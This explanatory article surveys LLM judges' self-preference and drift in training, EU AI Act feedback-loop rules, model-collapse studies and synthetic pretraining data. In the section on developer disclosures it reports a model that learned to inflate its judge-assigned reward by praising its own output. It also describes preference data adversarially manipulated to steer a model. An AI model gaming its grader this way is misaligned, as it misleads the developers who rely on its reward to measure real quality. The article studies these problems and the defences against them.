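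Giving the judge a few known answers can be even more effective. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judging prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model has no way to distinguish the answers the judge can check from those it can't, so empty reassurance risks a low score. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that having the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer also makes it much less likely to accept wrong answers.

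When a task has no known answers, developers can still look for signs of drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge gives higher scores, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning the training judge's preferences. The method would miss a drift towards a style that both judges favour.

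### What developers disclose

Developers such as Anthropic have disclosed that they use models as graders but have said much less about the effects. He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that a model can supply accurate rewards for its own maths.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions, with a language model as the judge. The model learned to raise its reward by praising its own output. In response, the developers had a rule-based checker decide part of the reward and extracted the prediction from any surrounding text before grading it. They also tried having the judge pick which of two responses came from a real environment, but this barely worked because good predictions were nearly identical to real responses.

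For maths and code, developers often avoid the problem by checking results directly. A paper by He and colleagues lists DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series among the models that improved through this kind of training. The risk of drift is therefore greatest in writing, advice and conversation, where a judge's taste matters more. Outsiders can't measure it well there because, as Li and colleagues point out, most developers don't disclose their training data.

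### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants and grading students, and those used as safety components of regulated products such as machinery. The rule was due to apply to systems with the listed purposes from August 2026 and to those in products from August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

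The rule seems meant for systems like the CV sorter that learns from reviewers' ratings. Its ranking influences which CVs people read and rate first, and those ratings change the ranking. If it slightly favours AI-written CVs, reviewers will rate more of them, and the developer would have to make sure those extra ratings don't reinforce the preference.

Most of the training described in this section falls outside Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops, because developers normally finish it before releasing the model and a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk by default. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models include no matching rule. If a company builds a hiring tool on such a model and the tool doesn't learn after its release, Article 15(4) doesn't require the company to address a preference the model acquired by training on its own judgements.

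Article 10 comes closer to covering this case. It requires developers who train high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. But it covers only biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. A preference for a chatbot's prose wouldn't clearly qualify unless it disadvantaged a legally protected group.

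## Models trained on text written by earlier models

Model output can also reach later models through the web, where it mixes with the other material developers collect. Each new model may then learn its predecessors' errors and omissions and add its own, which could lead to model collapse.

### The *Nature* experiment

Much of the public worry goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. This cut the model's perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then gave it the collection in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens for each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as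 the original, and repeated the process for several generations.

In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on no original text. They still learned part of the task, but predicted real Wikipedia text less well. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and the models got only slightly worse. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the extra passes may explain part of the difference.

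Later models produced more text that the first model would have been very likely to write, and also some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues were most concerned about the loss of rare content, which they say often matters to marginalised groups.

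The setup probably made the loss faster than it would be with ordinary chatbot text. The models produced text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. This removes unusual wording in every generation, in addition to what disappears by chance.

### How variety disappears by chance

Chance alone is enough to cause collapse, and a normal distribution shows how. Suppose a "model" consists of only a mean and a variance. Each round draws n numbers from the current distribution, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the next distribution. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, the estimate is slightly too small on average. After k rounds,

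expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Correcting this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues divided by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, and proved that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original variance. Most runs therefore lose variance, while a few with very high variance keep the average up. With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds. Without the correction, the median is about 13%, while the mean is about 37%.

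This takes a long time if the samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before the variance nearly vanishes grows roughly in proportion to n. They also studied words. If a word fails to appear in one generation's text, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it never returns. The table uses their formula to estimate how often a word survives:

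| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

The table doesn't include the size of the whole collection. A larger collection makes a word less likely to disappear only if the word also occurs more often in it. A word that occurs once in a collection of a trillion words is as likely to disappear as one that occurs once in a collection of a million.

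These calculations treat a model as a perfect tally of its training text. Real models learn imperfectly, which can speed up the loss, but they can also write sentences that were not in their training text. The calculations are therefore more useful for explaining the mechanism than for forecasting.

### Keeping the earlier data

In the setups described so far, each generation's output replaces the data before it. But old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing the data and accumulating it, which means adding each generation's output to everything that came before.

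"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" describes experiments with small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The error on test stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. With replacement, the error rose faster when the models chose words less randomly, which supports the suspicion about beam search in the *Nature* experiment.

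Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers replaced the old data with larger and larger sets of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each fitted model labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. After n generations,

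error with replacement = E × n

error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where E is the error of the first model, trained on real data. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E with replacement but only 1.63 times E with accumulation. It can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64 times E. The reason is that generation i's labels make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive. The noise they add to the fitted model shrinks by the same factor, and squaring it gives 1/i².

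The language tests are limited evidence about human writing because they used TinyStories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic, and children's stories contain few rare facts. Accumulating data also worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

The accumulation scenario also assumes that developers train on all the accumulated text, but the supply may grow faster than their budgets. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each generation of models on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing.

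New human text improves the outlook further. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) again used the normal distribution and let data accumulate in batches that mix new real numbers with synthetic ones, which the model can't tell apart. They proved that the estimates still converge on the true values if the real share of each batch stays above zero, however small.

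However, convergence can be very slow when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, and halving the squared error takes about twice as much data. If the batches are equal in size and 75% synthetic, halving it eventually takes about four times as much data, and at 90% about 32 times as much. New English articles may already be close to half synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting synthetic text is still worthwhile.

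### When more data stops helping

A bounded error can still be a serious problem if developers expect more data to keep reducing it. In *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers studied a single model trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. For linear regression with plenty of data,

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the true relationship. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

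Suppose σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.01, which equals the first term at 10,000 examples. Beyond that point, adding more of the same mixture helps little. If only 0.1% is synthetic, the second term is one millionth, which equals the first term only at 100 million examples. The paper's best-known claim, that one synthetic example in a thousand can cause collapse, is therefore correct for large enough datasets, but the effect may be far too small to notice in smaller ones.

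The formula can also apply to human-written data, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing. Inaccurate human text would set the same lower limit on the error.

This helps reconcile the result with the one for accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues keep c² fixed as the training set grows, whereas in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment the first generator learned from real data, so more real data would make its labels more accurate and lower the floor. The harm from synthetic text depends largely on the quality of the model that wrote it.

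Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on a collection of AI-written children's stories. Moderate amounts of text from a small GPT-2 model delayed the improvement that more training text normally brings. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but didn't observe this. They also tried to repair the synthetic data by repeatedly relabelling it with better models. In linear regression, this restored the normal rate of improvement, but throwing away the synthetic half of the data worked better.

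### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some are based on error on real data and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Others are based on changes in the model's output, such as less variety, missing rare content, blurred categories or invented content. One is based on how much additional data helps, and *Strong Model Collapse* uses that definition.

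Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

The same problem affects the theory and the experiment in the *Nature* paper. In its normal-distribution example, the distance from the original data grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts, not because rare values disappear. In an early version of the language experiment, the error rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the word means invented content, but not if it means an error that grows without limit.

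Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that synthetic text on the web won't make future models useless. Developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better, and the companies with the most advanced models already have large stores of text from before chatbots. The group estimates that collapse into a single repeated output would take trillions of generations, though the estimate covers only losses by chance. They still expect models to lose some rare content, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

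Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't a neutral review, but its criticism of the definitions still holds. Stronger warnings are still common. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which is true under only some of the eight definitions.

### Training on what a selector prefers

Most text that reaches a training set has been selected in some way. People post the better of two chatbot answers, and developers filter what they collect. Text therefore disappears through selection as well as by chance.

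Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a model that trains only on the selected part of its own output. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In their theory, the selector gives every output a reward and picks among the candidates with probabilities proportional to e^reward. With many candidates,

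new share = old share × e^reward / (average of e^reward)

Over the generations, the average reward rises to the highest level the first model could reach, and outputs with lower rewards disappear. Outputs that tie for the top reward keep their relative shares, so variety survives only among them.

This is a more general version of the drift in the illustration of self-rewarding training, where a judge with a 55% preference for its own style picked from pairs and raised that style's share from 50% to 73% in ten rounds. The drift is faster when the judge picks from many candidates. The odds of its style then rise by 22% in each round, because 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, and the share reaches 88% after ten rounds.

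Including unselected human text in the training data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if part of the training data in every round comes from the original distribution, the model stays within a bounded distance of that distribution. Selection still shifts the model, but only within that bound.

People's preferences may not stay fixed, though. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that people come to like what they see often. Under this assumption, one kind of output takes over completely if there is no outside data, and an early advantage can decide which one. With enough outside data, the system reaches the same mixture of outputs wherever it starts.

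The people selecting a model's training data can also be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes a model that learned from preferred images and generated more and more aeroplanes, the most popular category. The researchers then steered the model away from aeroplanes by manipulating 20% of the preference pairs. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't prevent this.

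### Filters that know the answer and filters that don't

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that checks each synthetic example and rejects errors, rather than picking a favourite. The next model trains only on the accepted examples. A good verifier can do more than prevent collapse, because each rejection adds information the model didn't have.

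In one test, researchers trained a small image model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, its digits eventually looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, the digits degraded badly. The improvement came from the verifier, which contributed knowledge that the 500 images lacked.

Their theory also shows that if the verifier is slightly wrong, successive models end up at the verifier's estimate instead of the true value. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, a model's estimate is 8, and the verifier's estimate is 11. The verifier accepts anything from 9 to 13. The model produces values scattered around 8, but only those of at least 9 survive, so the next model, which is trained on them, has an estimate above 9. After a few more rounds the estimate passes 10 and stops at 11,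 because the verifier then rejects as many values above it as below it.

Yi and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, a model repeatedly retrained on synthetic data that a verifier has filtered eventually converges to the verifier's own estimate. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. Early gains can therefore level off or reverse. The researchers report the same pattern after fine-tuning SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on the XSUM news summaries. Someone who stopped evaluating the model after a few rounds might see only the improvement.

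Developers may not need a perfect verifier if they use a reliable one on the hardest examples. Amin and colleagues (2025) found in *Escaping Collapse* that training on synthetic data worked better when they concentrated their labelling effort on those examples.

### From a biased judge to the next generation

These results suggest two ways self-preference could affect later models. A judge that overrates its own wrong answers acts as a slightly inaccurate verifier, and training on the answers it accepts would pull later models towards its mistakes. If the judge only favours its own phrasing, it acts as a selector with a small extra reward for one style, and that style could spread while accuracy stays the same.

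Some filters for training data already depend on a language model's ratings. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, based on ratings by Llama 3 70B. If Llama rates fluent AI prose more highly than it deserves, such a filter will let in too much of it. The filter is useful, though. In experiments at the AI company Hugging Face, a model trained on pages that scored 4 or 5 did much better than one trained on pages that scored 0 or 1.

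Source bias in search can affect training data indirectly, because retrievers influence which pages people read, link to and rewrite, and which sources an AI uses when it writes an article. Retrievers don't usually determine what enters the training data, since crawlers collect pages whether or not they rank well. The effect would be more direct if developers used a retriever to choose training documents.

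Each study covers only part of this chain. Li and colleagues measured how a judge favours models trained on its text, but only after one round of training. The study of search results at Naver measured rankings but did not involve retraining. Yi and colleagues retrained repeatedly with a biased verifier, but they assumed the bias in their theory instead of taking it from a judge with known self-preference.

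For a full test, researchers would first measure a judge's self-preference against substitute answers. That judge would then filter a set of candidate texts, and human raters or a judge from another model family would filter the same set. After training several generations of models on each selection, the researchers would compare the models' accuracy, style and retention of rare content. A third line of models, trained on a random selection, would show how much of the change came from synthetic data alone. A similar test could use a retriever with a known source bias and have models write new pages from its top results.

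The size of the combined effect will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test. Family preferences of a few points change the outcome only for texts close to the cut-off, and including human text in every round would weaken their effect further. But filters handle billions of pages, and nobody would notice a small, consistent bias by reading a few of them.

### Synthetic data in current training

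According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data company DatologyAI, developers ran short of informative web text once training sets reached trillions of tokens. Many now have a language model rephrase existing pages and train on the result. This differs from the loops above because the facts still come from the original page and only the presentation is new.

The Hugging Face study *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one collection, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. It also reports that the main training of several recent models included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

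Niklaus and colleagues also tested how well this works. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. In the mixtures, half of the tokens were high-quality web text and half were AI rewrites of such text:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web pages (FineWeb) | 8.8 |
| High-quality web pages (FineWeb) | 11.8 |
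| DCLM, the best web collection tested | 13.8 |
| Mixture with Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| Mixture with tables and questions about them | 14.8 |
| Mixture with maths problems | 15.3 |

The best rewrites clearly beat all the web text, but paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia did worse than DCLM. Rewriting therefore helps mainly when it turns the text into a more useful exercise. A generator with 1 billion parameters worked at least as well as one with 27 billion (15.3 and 14.8). The gains probably don't come from the generator's knowledge, since the larger model would have more.

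*It's All Training* (2026) describes a model with 600 million parameters trained only on a synthetic collection called SYNTH. It beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones, even after those models had received extra training in following instructions. The result may not extend to the best web text. When Niklaus and colleagues tested a synthetic collection of the same name, it scored only 10.0, well below DCLM.

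These experiments show that synthetic text doesn't always ruin a model. They don't test for slower harms, because each covers a single generation and benchmarks mostly test common knowledge. A model could score higher while forgetting things that no benchmark covers. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares which maths skills Llama 3 8B has mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. This can reveal a skill that got worse while others improved, which an average score would hide.

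Developers have two main defences against AI text they didn't choose to train on. They can keep human text in the mixture, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard remedy, and they can filter out poor text. The AI researcher Pablo Villalobos told Transformer, for its article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, that the filters developers already use against spam should catch poor AI text too. That is plausible for obvious junk, but a quality filter may give a high rating to fluent text that is missing details.

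### Whether models are becoming less varied

Model collapse hasn't stopped progress. Turgeman and Tirer note that models keep improving dramatically even though developers still train them on web text that nobody has fully cleaned. But overall performance is a poor guide to diversity, and Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of diversity a real problem that is already happening.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written web pages resemble each other more than human-written ones do. This shows that current models write within a narrower range than people do, but not that training on earlier models' text caused it. The theory of Ferbach and colleagues predicts that training on preferred answers would also narrow the range, even if every page on the web were human-written. Many people also ask chatbots for the same few kinds of page, which could make the pages more alike.

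Researchers could separate these causes by training identical models on web text from before and after November 2022, without preference training, and comparing how varied their writing is and how many rare facts they know. They would need to match the two collections by topic and quality, because the web has changed in other ways since then. Training a second pair of models on the later text, one with the pages that a detector flags as AI-written and one without, would help control for those changes, though the detector's mistakes would blur the difference.
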